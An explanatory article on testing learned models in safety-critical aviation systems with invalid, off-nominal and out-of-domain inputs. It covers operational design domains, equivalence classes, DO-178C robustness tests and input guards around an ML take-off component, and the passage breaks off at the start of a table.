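# Testing learned models with invalid and off-nominal inputs

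## What an invalid input is, and what an operational design domain is

Software testers check that a program gives the right output for ordinary inputs. They also test it with inputs it should refuse, such as the date 31 February or a negative weight. Since they can't try every input, they divide the possible inputs into classes, including classes of invalid inputs, and test one member of each. This method suits programs whose rules engineers write down before coding. A machine-learning model's behaviour is learned from data, and engineers disagree about how to define such classes for these models and about what a test with an invalid input shows.

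### A take-off system and a bad altitude

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) describes a component that works during take-off. Its inputs are altitude and Mach number (true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound), and its output could be a setting for the flight controls. The specification allows Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. If the component receives an altitude of 20,000 feet, either the reading is wrong or the aircraft is not taking off, because no airport has a runway as high as 15,000 feet. In both cases, the component should have no influence on the controls.

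The component contains a learned model, a function whose parameters engineers fitted to data. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write such a function as h_θ in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Training is a search for the parameters θ that bring h_θ as close as possible to a target function, which the engineers know only through labelled examples. Neural networks and decision trees are both learned models in this sense.

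Several processing steps lie between the sensors and the model, so it helps to have separate words for their inputs and outputs. A signal is a raw value from a sensor or another system, with its timing and status, such as a pressure reading with a time stamp and a flag that shows whether the sensor works. A feature is a processed value that the model takes as input, such as a Mach number computed from several pressure readings and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attribute is a property of the operating situation, whether or not the model receives it. The air temperature over the runway is an attribute of every take-off, though in this example it is not a feature. Aviation engineers call one or more learned models, together with their pre-processing and post-processing, an ML constituent.

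A fault can be visible at one of these stages and invisible at the next. For example, a dead pressure sensor is obvious from its status flag, but if pre-processing drops the flag and fills the gap with the last good reading, the feature that reaches the model looks normal.

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that testers treat as interchangeable, so testing one counts as testing all of them. For the take-off component, altitudes above 15,000 feet could form an invalid class, because the specification excludes them from normal processing. If the component handles 20,000 feet correctly, the tester does not also test 21,000. The tester judges the result with a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test passed. For an altitude in this class, the rule might be that the system raises a fault within a tenth of a second and hands the controls to a conventional program.

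### The operational design domain

The limits on altitude and Mach number are part of the component's operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which a system, or one layer of it, must work properly. The idea comes from road vehicles. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines the ODD as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system or feature "is designed to function". For example, an automated vehicle might operate only inside a military base, only below 25 miles per hour or only in daylight. The original 2014 version relied more on the term "driving mode", a type of vehicle operation such as merging onto an expressway. An ODD can include several driving modes and add limits on place, weather and time.

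The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the definition for aviation so that it applies to an ML constituent, a part of a larger system, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) interprets EASA's definition as covering any AI-based system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the ODD to general systems such as multi-modal models, which handle several kinds of data at once. It argues that most assessments of algorithms audit a system's general properties and ignore the conditions of its use, so it calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended application.

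Moving the concept into aviation also changed its structure. Kaakai and colleagues begin with the operational domain of the whole product, meaning all the foreseeable conditions in which it should work, and allocate portions of it to the layers below. Each layer therefore has its own ODD. In their example, the ML constituent must handle take-offs from as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but the engineers have too little data to train a model on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. A take-off at minus 500 feet is then inside the constituent's ODD but outside the model's. This is why the phrase "outside the ODD" is unclear unless the layer is named. The constituent still has to handle that take-off sensibly, for instance by passing it to another function.

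Kaakai and colleagues add the health of the system to the obvious parameters of an ODD, such as weather and speed. This parameter specifies whether the system should work only when everything else works, or also with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Engineers can thus place a sensor failure inside the ODD. SAE International's taxonomy for road vehicles instead lists a system failure and an exit from the ODD as two separate triggers for the fallback, which is whatever the driver or the system does when normal automated driving cannot continue. For example, a radar failure at noon on a permitted road is a system failure but not an exit from the ODD.

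Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is still loosely defined. Some engineers use it to mean the conditions they would ideally expect, while others mean the conditions they can actually specify. For a model that works on camera images, the limits can apply to the aircraft's position and the weather, or to the brightness and contrast of the picture, and these two sets of limits do not necessarily match.

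### Four properties that come apart

Writers often treat four terms for problematic inputs as if they were interchangeable. An input is *invalid* if the specification's rules for inputs exclude it from normal processing, as with a value out of range or a time stamp that is too old. *Off-nominal* means departing from normal operation. NASA's *Off Nominal Testing*, a page of guidance for the agency's software engineers, applies the word to a system's behaviour and lists the causes as out-of-range data values, events in an unpredicted sequence, and problems with hardware, memory or networks. Engineers also use the word for the conditions that cause the behaviour. *Outside the ODD* (operational design domain) describes the situation in which the system is operating. *Out-of-distribution* means unlike the data on which the model was trained.

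The last two cause the most confusion. Dario and colleagues note that in theory the training distribution and the ODD are unrelated, and that some inputs inside the ODD are out-of-distribution while some training data may lie outside the ODD. They still draw the training distribution inside the ODD, because developers generally collect training data to represent an ODD they have already specified. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use "out-of-distribution" for both and distinguish them by whether the reference point is the model or the ODD. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt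 Model Performance* (2025) treats the two as separate conditions and makes the pre-processing or the system's architecture responsible for both.

The table lists cases in which some of the four properties hold and others do not. The take-off cases follow Kaakai and colleagues, and the sign cases are adapted from Hodge and colleagues.

| Case | Invalid | Off-nominal | Outside the ODD | Out-of-distribution |
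|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two airspeed sensors has failed and the model works from the other; the ODD includes this failure and so do the training data | No | Yes | No | No |
| A rare European sign, almost absent from the training images | No | No | No | Yes |
| A Chinese sign, where the training images happened to include Chinese signs | No | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary cargo take-off at Mach 0.45, where the specification and the training data both stop at 0.4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
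| A take-off 500 feet below sea level | For the model only | No | For the model only | Yes |
| An altitude of 20,000 feet that a scaling error turns into 2,000 | Not by the value received | Yes | The aircraft is; the value received is not | No |

The Chinese sign and the cargo aircraft are both outside the ODD, but only the cargo aircraft produces an invalid input. Mach number is an input feature, so the ODD's limit on it is also a rule about inputs. No simple rule about pixels separates a Chinese sign from a European one, so until somebody finds a way to turn the limit to European signs into a check on images, a picture of a Chinese sign counts as a valid input.

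Heavy aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, according to Kaakai and colleagues, so the designers either meant to exclude cargo aircraft or missed a requirement. If they missed one, a component that rejects Mach 0.45 will pass its test even though its operator needs it to work at that speed, and the fault lies in the specification.

The scaling error does the reverse, since it makes a bad input look good. An altitude of 2,000 feet is within every limit, and the component returns a wrong setting for the controls. Something similar happens without any error in the data when the specification omits an attribute that matters. Kaakai and colleagues' ODD has only two parameters, altitude and airspeed. In air warmer than that of the training flights, the point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet is still within both limits, but it draws a response that suits Mach 0.225. Temperature appears nowhere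 in the specification, so a tester who builds invalid classes from the specification will not build one that contains this case. (Kaakai and colleagues sort such cases into data categories, which they offer as reference terms for aviation guidance.)

None of the four properties determines whether the model's output is wrong. Dario and colleagues cite Guerin and others, who found that a model may handle some out-of-distribution inputs well and fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data. They call the set of inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate its scope. Engineers can write down an ODD in advance, but the scope depends on how training turned out.

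### Two meanings of robustness

Tests with abnormal inputs are called robustness tests, and "robustness" has two meanings. In safety engineering, it means responding acceptably when something is abnormal. Delseny and colleagues report that DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, defines it as the extent to which software can continue to operate correctly "despite abnormal inputs and ...". Under the standard, engineers specify how the software should respond, review the design and code for the mechanisms that produce that response, and write test cases, usually with tools such as equivalence classes and invalid values. NASA's criterion is slightly looser, since a system also passes if it operates safely or degrades gracefully.

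In much of machine learning, robustness means that the output stays stable under small changes to a valid input. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, a report for the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, give the usual conditions. A model f that returns a number is robust if

|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ δ whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original input, Δ the change to it, ε the largest change under consideration and δ the largest tolerable change in the output. For a classifier the condition is stricter: within the same distance ε the class must not change at all. A classifier cannot meet this everywhere, because it must have a boundary somewhere at which one class gives way to another. A model that returned the same output for every input would meet both conditions perfectly and be useless, as Redman and colleagues observe.

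Stability of this kind is little evidence that a model handles the bad altitude correctly. If the take-off model returns the same control setting for 20,000 feet and 20,001 feet, it is stable there, but it has still failed if anything acts on that setting. The acceptable response to an abnormal input is often a sharp change, such as an alarm or a refusal. Testers can check stability just by comparing two outputs, but to check the response they need a rule for what it should be. Testing with invalid and off-nominal inputs concerns robustness in the safety engineer's sense. This overlaps with stability in the case of sensor noise, which a tester can treat as a small Δ, but a sensor that fails outright may move the input much further than any ε a developer would choose.

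### What a learned model changes

A learned model typically returns an output of normal form for almost any array of numbers of the right shape, even when the values are invalid. A conventional program, by contrast, runs special code for the bad values its programmers foresaw and may well stop when it meets one they didn't. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them through simple functions, and this arithmetic works as well for an altitude of 20,000 feet as for 2,000. A decision tree compares the altitude with a threshold and follows one branch or the other. A road-sign classifier that must choose among its known classes will label a photograph of a cow as some road sign. One exception is a missing reading coded as "not a number", which can spoil the arithmetic and so make the problem visible, though the same reading coded as zero will not.

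The output does not reliably indicate a problem either. Dario and colleagues list overconfidence in wrong predictions as a known weakness of deep neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes how a system that guides landings from camera images can produce a numerically confident output from an image that looks valid pixel by pixel, even though the internal features on which the output should rest are missing.

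A tester also needs an oracle, which is a specification of correct behaviour to compare the output with. Redman and colleagues explain that aviation's assurance processes need explicitly specified behaviour, which engineers can trace down to the source code. Many applications of deep learning have no detailed specification, because engineers often turn to machine learning when they cannot write one in full. Delseny and colleagues give the example of pedestrian detection, where the space of possible images is too large to specify, so nobody can define exactly what an abnormal image is. The take-off component is an easier case, because its two inputs have limits and a tester can write invalid classes for them in minutes. Even so, there is no correct take-off setting at 20,000 feet, so no document can give the tester one to compare with the output.

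Some engineers use rules to divide invalid inputs into classes, as they would for conventional software. Others keep invalid inputs away from the model and test the checks and fallback around it. A third group tests the model itself outside its domain. They disagree about whether one test represents its whole class, whether a system can recognise invalid inputs in operation, what counts as a pass when no output is correct, and whether anyone can define invalid classes for images, text and agents (systems that choose and carry out a series of actions).

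## First view: partition invalid inputs by rule, as for conventional software

Engineers who carry the textbook method over to learned models argue that an input is invalid because the specification excludes it, whatever the program does with it. An altitude of 20,000 feet is invalid for the take-off component whether a neural network or a printed table supplies the control setting. Testers can therefore write the invalid classes before anyone trains a model and reuse them each time someone retrains it. Before an input reaches the model, conventional code also reads the sensor's message, checks the time stamp, converts units and scales the result. A fault in any of these steps can give the model a bad feature, and software testers have decades of experience with such faults.

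### What the avionics standard requires

The airborne software standard DO-178C separates normal-range tests from robustness tests. Normal-range tests cover each integer or real-valued input with values from valid equivalence classes, including boundary values at the edges of those classes, while robustness tests use values from invalid classes. If the altitude sensor reports whole feet, the normal-range tests for the take-off component might use 5,000 feet from the middle of the range and −1,300 and 15,000 from its edges. The robustness tests might use −1,301 and 15,001. Values at and next to the edge are useful because programmers easily write "less than" where they mean "less than or equal to", and a test at 30,000 feet would not reveal that mistake.

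*DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), which compares the standard with its predecessor, explains that DO-178C requires every test, normal or robustness, to come from a requirement. Previously, some engineers treated robustness tests as a supplement to the tests they derived from requirements. Defensive programming, such as checking each divisor for zero, doesn't replace a requirement that specifies the correct response to abnormal inputs.

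The tester who sends 15,001 feet thus needs a document that gives the right response. According to NASA, project documents often omit the causes of off-nominal behaviour and the required reaction, or describe them vaguely. NASA uses the term "bad surprise" for harmful behaviour that no requirement covers, such as a crash that happens because nobody specified an error-handling routine. A NASA design principle requires flight software to detect and respond safely to many causes of off-nominal behaviour, including wrongly formatted commands, out-of-range values, corrupted data and memory bits stuck at one value. The tester still has to find out what "safely" means for a particular component. Testers who write invalid classes face this question early, because a class without an expected response can't become a test.

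### From a relation to a representative

Cantone (2020), in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a report for the US Naval Air Warfare Center, works out what DO-178C means by an equivalence class. The derivation starts with a binary relation, a rule that determines for any two inputs whether they belong together. A relation sorts inputs cleanly into classes if it has three properties:

- It is reflexive: every input is related to itself.
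- It is symmetric: if a is related to b, then b is related to a.
- It is transitive: if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c.

A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation. It partitions the inputs into classes, so that every input falls into exactly one class. Any member of a class can represent the rest, because they are all equivalent under the relation. Cantone illustrates this with a thousand line segments scattered over a plane, using "parallel" as the relation. If the segments fall into seven classes, someone who wants to study the angles between them needs only seven segments, one from each class.

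Closeness doesn't produce classes in this way. Cantone gives the example of the relation "differs by at most 2", which isn't transitive because 3 is related to 5 and 5 to 7, but 3 isn't related to 7. A tester who groups altitudes because they lie near each other therefore has no partition unless someone fixes where each group ends. The stability condition that machine-learning researchers call robustness also relies on closeness, so it doesn't divide inputs into classes either.

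For testing, Cantone proposes treating two inputs as equivalent if they make the program follow the same code path. This relation has all three properties. A conventional range check for altitude has one path for values that are too low, another for values that are too high and a third for the rest, so three tests cover it.

Test cases should come from the software's requirements, not from reading the code and writing one test for each path. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two standards bodies behind DO-178C, took this position in *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022), though its papers are not official guidance. It was replying to some engineers who thought DO-178C permitted one test per path, because the standard's definition of a test case mentions exercising "a particular program path" as a possible purpose. On the Forum's reading, Cantone's relation explains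 why one member of a class can be enough, while the classes themselves come from the specification.

This distinction supports partitioning by rule for learned models. A typical neural network runs the same arithmetic on almost every input, so the same-path relation would put 2,000 and 20,000 feet in one class. A relation based on requirements still separates them, because it treats two inputs as equivalent only if the specification prescribes the same response to both. As long as the specification gives one response for each input, this relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it partitions the inputs. It doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the members of a class alike.

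### Classes for signals

The tester builds invalid classes for a signal by listing the conditions a valid signal meets and breaking them one at a time. Suppose the altitude sensor must send a number between −1,300 and 15,000 feet twenty times a second. Each reading must also carry a time stamp no more than 100 milliseconds old and arrive before the component computes its next output. The tester can derive eight classes from these conditions.

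| Invalid class | Condition that it breaks | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Below range | The altitude is at least −1,300 feet | −1,301 feet |
| Above range | The altitude is at most 15,000 feet | 15,001 feet |
| Missing | Every message contains a reading | A message with an empty altitude field |
| Not-a-number | The reading is a number | The code that computers use for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero |
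| Stuck | The reading follows the aircraft's movement | Exactly 2,000 feet for ten seconds of climb, with fresh time stamps |
| Stale | The sensor took the reading recently | A reading that arrives on time but is two seconds old |
| Late | The reading arrives before the component needs it | A message that arrives 30 milliseconds after the deadline |
| Wrong rate | The sensor sends twenty readings a second | Five readings a second, or forty |

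A tester can check the first four classes with a single message. The other four involve time, so testing them requires a sequence of messages and equipment that controls when each one arrives. These classes also need more careful rules. An aircraft rolling along a level runway stays at one altitude, so a rule that rejects any reading unchanged for ten seconds would reject good data. The rule has to include another signal, such as the rate of climb.

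NASA's guidance describes two techniques that suit these cases. In fault injection, engineers corrupt a variable or simulate a failed network while the software runs. To test events in the wrong order, they draw the system's normal behaviour as a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to the next. A tool then adds every missing event to each state and tests whether the system ignores it. For the take-off component, a test might send "aircraft airborne" while the aircraft is still parked. Tests of repeated events on a NASA messaging system showed that software could receive a single published message twice, so duplicate messages could form a ninth class.

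Not-a-number (NaN) needs its own class because two range checks that look equivalent can treat it differently. Comparing NaN with a number using <, >, ≤ or ≥ always gives false. A check that rejects an altitude if it is below the minimum or above the maximum therefore lets NaN through, while a check that accepts an altitude only if it is at least the minimum and at most the maximum rejects NaN. The two checks agree on every ordinary number, so no test with an ordinary altitude can reveal the difference.

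The consequences depend on the model. Arithmetic on NaN gives NaN, so a neural network may return NaN as its output, where a later check can catch it. A decision tree may instead treat every comparison with the altitude as false, follow the matching branches and return a normal control setting. Some neural networks also lose the NaN before the output. Many replace negative numbers with zero, and if the code does this by keeping a value only when it is greater than zero, it replaces NaN with zero too. One NaN input to a fully connected layer then makes every unit in that layer produce zero, so the network returns the same plausible setting whatever its other inputs are.

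### Classes for features

Features need their own classes, because pre-processing can corrupt a good signal. The simplest fault is a wrong type, such as the text "5000" where the model expects a number. Many programs stop when this happens, which at least makes the fault obvious.

A wrong unit is harder to detect. If the altitude arrives in metres, a take-off from 4,900 feet appears as one from about 1,500 feet. A value in metres is closer to zero than the same altitude in feet, so every valid altitude stays within the limits and a range check can't catch the error. The tester needs another rule, such as one that checks a unit label in the message or compares the altitude with a second altimeter's reading.

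Range checks also miss some errors in the order or scale of features. If someone swaps altitude and Mach number before scaling, a range check catches the Mach number of 5,000. It misses the swap if both features have already been scaled to lie between 0 and 1, because either value is then acceptable in either place. Similarly, a range check catches an altitude of 5,000 that pre-processing should have scaled to one third. But if pre-processing divides by 15,000 twice, the result is about 0.00002, which is within the limits and indicates a take-off at sea level.

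Some features are categories. Suppose a later version of the model also receives the state of the runway, and engineers trained it on "dry", "wet" and "icy". Pre-processing commonly gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If the input is "slush", some programs stop with an error. Others put a 0 in all three columns, which gives the model a pattern that never occurs in its training data, although each 0 is valid by itself.

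An impossible combination is a set of values that are each valid separately but cannot occur together. For example, true airspeed and air temperature together determine the Mach number, because the speed of sound depends on temperature. At 15 degrees Celsius, 200 knots is about Mach 0.3, so if a model receives 15 degrees Celsius, 200 knots and Mach 0.1, at least one of them is wrong. Separate limits on each input do not capture this rule, so the tester must know the physics to define the class.

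### Automatic checks against a schema

Engineers can collect many of these rules in a schema, a machine-readable list that gives each field's type, its permitted range or categories, and whether it may be empty. A program compares every incoming record with the schema and rejects or flags those that don't fit. Testers can also use the schema to produce invalid records by breaking one rule at a time.

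Writing a schema by hand takes work, so some tools infer one from data. *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning* (Herbold and Haar, 2020) describes a method by Breck and colleagues in which engineers review the inferred schema before use. A program then generates random data that fit the schema and feeds them to the learning algorithm. If the algorithm fails, the schema may be too loose, and engineers can tighten it so that it rejects records with the same fault before they cause a failure during prediction. The method needs many samples from an application already in use. An inferred schema also reflects only the data collected so far, so it may reject a rare but legitimate value, and it will accept a common error unless the engineers notice it.

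Researchers have also trained models to classify inputs as valid or invalid. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) added such models to ACETest, a tool that generates inputs for functions in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. Average generation time fell from 54.8 to 21.4 seconds. For 22 known bugs, the models correctly classified 16 of the triggering inputs as valid. The paper calls the effect on bug-finding negligible, but a tester who discarded the other six inputs would have missed more than a quarter of those bugs. An engineer can at least read and correct an explicit rule that misclassifies an input.

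### Why testers break one rule at a time

After defining the classes, the tester combines them into tests. The usual textbook advice is to make only one input invalid per test, because the rejection of one invalid input can hide a missing check on another. Suppose the take-off component checks altitude first and its programmer forgot to check the Mach number. A test with 20,000 feet and Mach 0.9 passes because the altitude check rejects the input. A test with 5,000 feet and Mach 0.9 reveals the omission, because only the Mach number is invalid.

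Automatic test generators don't always follow this advice. *Evaluating Large Language Models for the Generation of Unit Tests* (2025) compared tests written by GPT and by people. Both identified the classes correctly, but GPT was inconsistent about testing each class separately, and its boundary values tended to lie further from the edges. *DSpec2Test* (2026), a generator that works from formal specifications, does fix only one variable at a boundary value in each test, but for a different reason, which is that fixing several at once could create contradictory constraints.

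Tests that change one input at a time miss faults that occur together, as real faults often do. Suppose the component replaces a missing Mach number with an estimate based on satellite-derived speed and the altitude reading. This works in the test because the altitude is valid. In flight, the same computer may supply both the Mach number and the altitude. If that computer fails, the component has no altitude reading to use in the estimate, and no test in the set covers this case.

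### Counting the tests

Testing every combination would cover that case, but the number of tests rises quickly. If each of n inputs has one valid class and two invalid classes (too low and too high), testing every combination takes 3ⁿ tests. Testing one invalid class at a time takes only 1 + 2n. One test has all inputs valid, and each input adds two more.

| Inputs | One invalid class at a time | Every combination |
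|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 |
| 14 | 29 | 4,782,969 |

At one test a second, the 29 tests take half a minute and the full set takes 55 days. With all eight invalid classes from the table of signals, fourteen inputs need 113 tests if at most one input is invalid in each test, and about 23 trillion if every combination is tested.

Pairwise testing is a compromise in which the tester chooses a set of tests so that, for any two inputs, every combination of their classes appears at least once. The idea is that most faults that depend on a combination of values depend on only two. If engineers give the take-off component two more inputs, air temperature and aircraft weight, nine tests are enough to cover every pair of classes.

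| Test | Altitude | Mach number | Temperature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 2 | Valid | Low | Low | Low |
| 3 | Valid | High | High | High |
| 4 | Low | Valid | Low | High |
| 5 | Low | Low | High | Valid |
| 6 | Low | High | Valid | Low |
| 7 | High | Valid | High | Low |
| 8 | High | Low | Valid | High |
| 9 | High | High | Low | Valid |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of valid, low and high. The number of tests also grows slowly with the number of inputs. Eighteen tests are enough for fourteen inputs. To build these tests, the tester divides the inputs into four groups of at most four and uses the table twice. In the first nine tests, all inputs in a group follow the same column, and each group uses a different column. In the other nine, the inputs within each group follow different columns.

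The table works poorly for invalid inputs, however, because every test except the first contains three invalid values, so one fault can hide another. If the component checks altitude first and stops at the first problem, six of the nine tests exercise only the altitude check. Testers can deal with this by testing each invalid class separately and then adding pairwise tests. Alternatively, engineers can require the component to report every invalid input it finds, so that testers can see which checks worked. Neither approach covers a fault that appears only when three particular values occur together.

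Both commercial and free tools can generate the combinations. *WebMAC* (2026), a system for testing websites, derives classes for each parameter, combines them using Microsoft's PICT and creates a test oracle for each combination. For a learned model, creating the oracles is likely to be harder than generating the combinations.

### Tests of machine-learning libraries

Herbold and Haar tried the textbook method on the software that trains models. They ran their experiments in July 2020, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design shows what such tests can and can't detect. They used smoke tests, which check whether a program's most important functions run at all. Each test generated a data set with a particular difficulty, trained a model on it and, for classification, used the model to make predictions. A test failed if the software crashed.

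The tests covered 53 classification algorithms, which assign inputs to known categories, and 19 clustering algorithms, which group inputs without being given categories. The algorithms came from Weka, scikit-learn and Spark MLlib, three mature libraries. The tests found eleven previously unreported bugs. Eight came from a single test that used numbers up to 1.7 × 10³⁰⁸, close to the largest that the standard 64-bit number format can store. One of these eight made seven Weka algorithms call themselves repeatedly until the memory ran out. The other three bugs came from data in which all values were zero, all examples belonged to one category, or each example had a unique category value. A small neural network in TensorFlow passed every test.

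The journal version of *Smoke testing for machine learning* (Herbold and Haar, 2022) still gives the number of classification tests as both 21 and 22. It describes 22 by name, so that number appears to be correct. Only four of these tests found bugs.

Herbold and Haar varied hyperparameters as well as data. Hyperparameters are settings that an engineer chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. By changing one at a time and leaving the others at their defaults, they found six bugs that they could have missed with default settings alone. For scikit-learn's neural-network classifier, this took 33 combinations of settings, compared with 1,101 for pairwise testing and 45,349,632 for testing every combination.

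These results support the claim that old methods still find faults in machine-learning software. They are weaker evidence about invalid inputs, because most of the test data were extreme but valid. Herbold and Haar explain that all their tests belong to two textbook classes, valid numbers and valid categories, which they split into smaller ones. They left out missing values because the right treatment depends on the algorithm. They also found the boundaries of a valid data set unclear. A training algorithm receives thousands of examples together and may fail because of their distribution, even if each value is unremarkable.

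One of the tests resembles the bad-altitude problem. It trained a classifier on values between 0 and 1 and then used it to classify values between 100 and 101. No algorithm crashed, so all of them passed. This is reasonable for a library, since its specification allows any number. In a deployed system that specifies inputs between 0 and 1, the same values would form an invalid class, and a classifier that assigned them to a category would be a hazard unless something else rejected them. The tests could not detect this hazard because they checked only for crashes, not for wrong outputs.

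The libraries did reject some data deliberately. Three tree-based classifiers in scikit-learn rejected the largest numbers with a message that they supported only the 32-bit range. Yet they accepted values up to 10¹⁰⁰, also far outside that range. Herbold and Haar note that the official documentation mentioned none of the exceptions they encountered, so a tester who wrote input classes from the documentation could not have predicted them. Developers fixed three of the scikit-learn bugs before the paper appeared, but the Spark developers declined to fix theirs.

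A more recent experiment comes closer to testing invalid values. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven strategies for choosing inputs to test GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics chip. Sarkar used each strategy eight times on every kernel, 16 of them correct and 10 with deliberately planted bugs, for a total of 1,456 tests. The table shows how often four of the strategies flagged a faulty kernel and how often they raised a false alarm on a correct one.

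| Strategy | Faulty kernels flagged | Correct kernels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sizes (128, 256 or 512 values) | 64% | 0% |
| Boundary sizes (1, 3 or 7 values) | 78% | 0% |
| Ordinary data with 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Extreme values, including NaN and infinity | 99% | 94% |

Boundary sizes worked well on two faulty versions of softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. A kernel processes data in fixed-size blocks, and these versions handled partly filled blocks wrongly. Ordinary sizes filled the blocks exactly, so they never exposed the bug, whereas boundary sizes exposed it in 100% of tests for one version and 62% for the other. But on a faulty kernel for attention, another common operation, boundary sizes exposed the bug in only 25% of tests, compared with 50% for a mixture of sizes.

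The 99% figure for extreme values is misleading. A correct kernel that receives NaN returns NaN, but the checking program counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference kernel gave the same result. Sarkar acknowledges that the experiment can't separate real detections from these false alarms. Since the strategy also flagged 94% of correct kernels, a flag is weak evidence of a bug. The planted bugs and the single graphics card also limit how far the results apply. The invalid values took only a few lines of code to generate, but the false alarms arose because the checking program had the wrong rule for how a kernel should respond to them. DO-178C requires engineers to write down the correct response before they test.

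## Second view: keep invalid inputs from the model and test what surrounds it

Engineers can specify how the take-off component as a whole should respond to an altitude of 20,000 feet, but they can't specify a correct output for the model. Some conclude that the model should never receive such an input. They test the code around the model, which has to intercept the input and respond to it.

Kaakai and colleagues make this case for aviation. Their work is part of a joint committee effort by SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment. The committee is drafting a standard for machine learning, and some of the standard's concepts come from the paper.

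### Each layer handles what the next one may not receive

Kaakai and colleagues define an input as invalid only in relation to a layer of the system. The take-off model is inside the ML constituent, which is inside a subsystem that also contains conventional software.

The requirements come in pairs because each limit on an inner layer creates a task for the layer outside it, with its own requirement, code and tests. Take-offs below sea level are in the constituent's ODD but not the model's, so the constituent must receive and process these inputs, and the model must not receive them. An input of 20,000 feet must reach the subsystem but not the constituent. This helps with the problem NASA describes, in which project documents omit the response to abnormal inputs. An engineer who writes "zero feet or above" for the model also has to write what the constituent will do below zero.

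Kaakai and colleagues also want engineers to keep anomalous inputs out of the training data, because they aren't part of the function that the model should learn. The model therefore never learns how to respond to an invalid altitude such as 20,000 feet, and its output there is whatever its fitted parameters happen to produce. This is acceptable only with a working input guard, which checks whether an input may reach the model or whether anything may use the model's output.

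### The take-off envelope, point by point

To decide which layer must handle an input, Kaakai and colleagues sort inputs into categories:

- A *nominal* input lies in the interior of the ODD.
- An *edge case* has exactly one parameter at the highest or lowest permitted value.
- A *feasible corner case* has two or more parameters at such extremes, in a combination that the system must handle.
- An *infeasible corner case* also combines extreme values, but the ODD excludes the combination.
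- An *outlier* lies outside the ODD. Infeasible corner cases are outliers too.
- An *inlier* lies inside the ODD only because an error in data processing put it there.
- A *novelty* satisfies every limit in the specification, but would be an outlier if the specification included a parameter that its writers left out.

The paper's formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" extreme value, which would make every edge case a corner case. The list above follows the paper's examples instead, which all have two extreme values. The word "inlier" can also be confusing, since statisticians often use it for an ordinary data point.

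The same input can fall into different categories for the constituent and the model. The constituent's ODD covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model's ODD has the same limits except that altitude starts at zero, so an input with an altitude of −500 feet can be inside the constituent's ODD but is outside the model's.

| Mach number and altitude | For the model | For the constituent |
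|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at 0 feet | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 at 0 feet | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 feet | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| 0 at 15,000 feet | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |
| 0.35 at 20,000 feet | Outlier | Outlier |
| 0.5 at −1,300 feet | Outlier | Outlier, unless the specification should have included cargo aircraft |

Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is the fastest permitted take-off from the lowest permitted altitude. A tester working from the constituent's specification treats it as a boundary test and expects a control setting, while one working from the model's specification treats it as a robustness case and expects a refusal. Both are right, and the constituent passes if it produces a setting without using the model. If an engineer instead puts a single range check in front of the model and gives it the constituent's limits, the altitude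 passes, pre-processing divides it by 15,000, and the model receives −0.087 on a scale that should start at zero. The model then returns a setting that looks normal.

Kaakai and colleagues draw the take-off envelope as a pentagon that excludes Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, an impossible combination because no runway is that high. Separate range checks on Mach number and altitude would accept this point, because together they define a rectangle that includes it.

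Inliers and novelties aren't in the table because their coordinates don't identify them. An input of Mach 0.35 at 2,000 feet is nominal if the aircraft is at 2,000 feet, but it is an inlier if the aircraft is at 20,000 feet and a scaling error removed a zero. A tester has to reproduce the cause of such an input rather than choose it from a list of values, for instance by putting the scaling error into the pre-processing code.

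### From a category to a test

Kaakai and colleagues arrange their categories in tables. For each category and layer, the tables list possible effects, requirements and ways to reduce the risk. Some of these measures belong to the design stage, such as collecting more training data, and others work during flight, such as switching to a conventional program. An engineer can use the tables as a procedure:

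1. Write down the limits of every layer.
2. Take an input, or a fault that could produce one, and find its category at each layer.
3. Describe what could happen if the input reached that layer.
4. State which layer must not receive it and which must handle it.
5. Choose a measure that makes this happen.
6. Test the measure.

The paper stops at the fifth step. The next table applies the procedure to the take-off component and adds tests.

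| Input | Category and layer | Possible effect | Requirement | Measure | Test |
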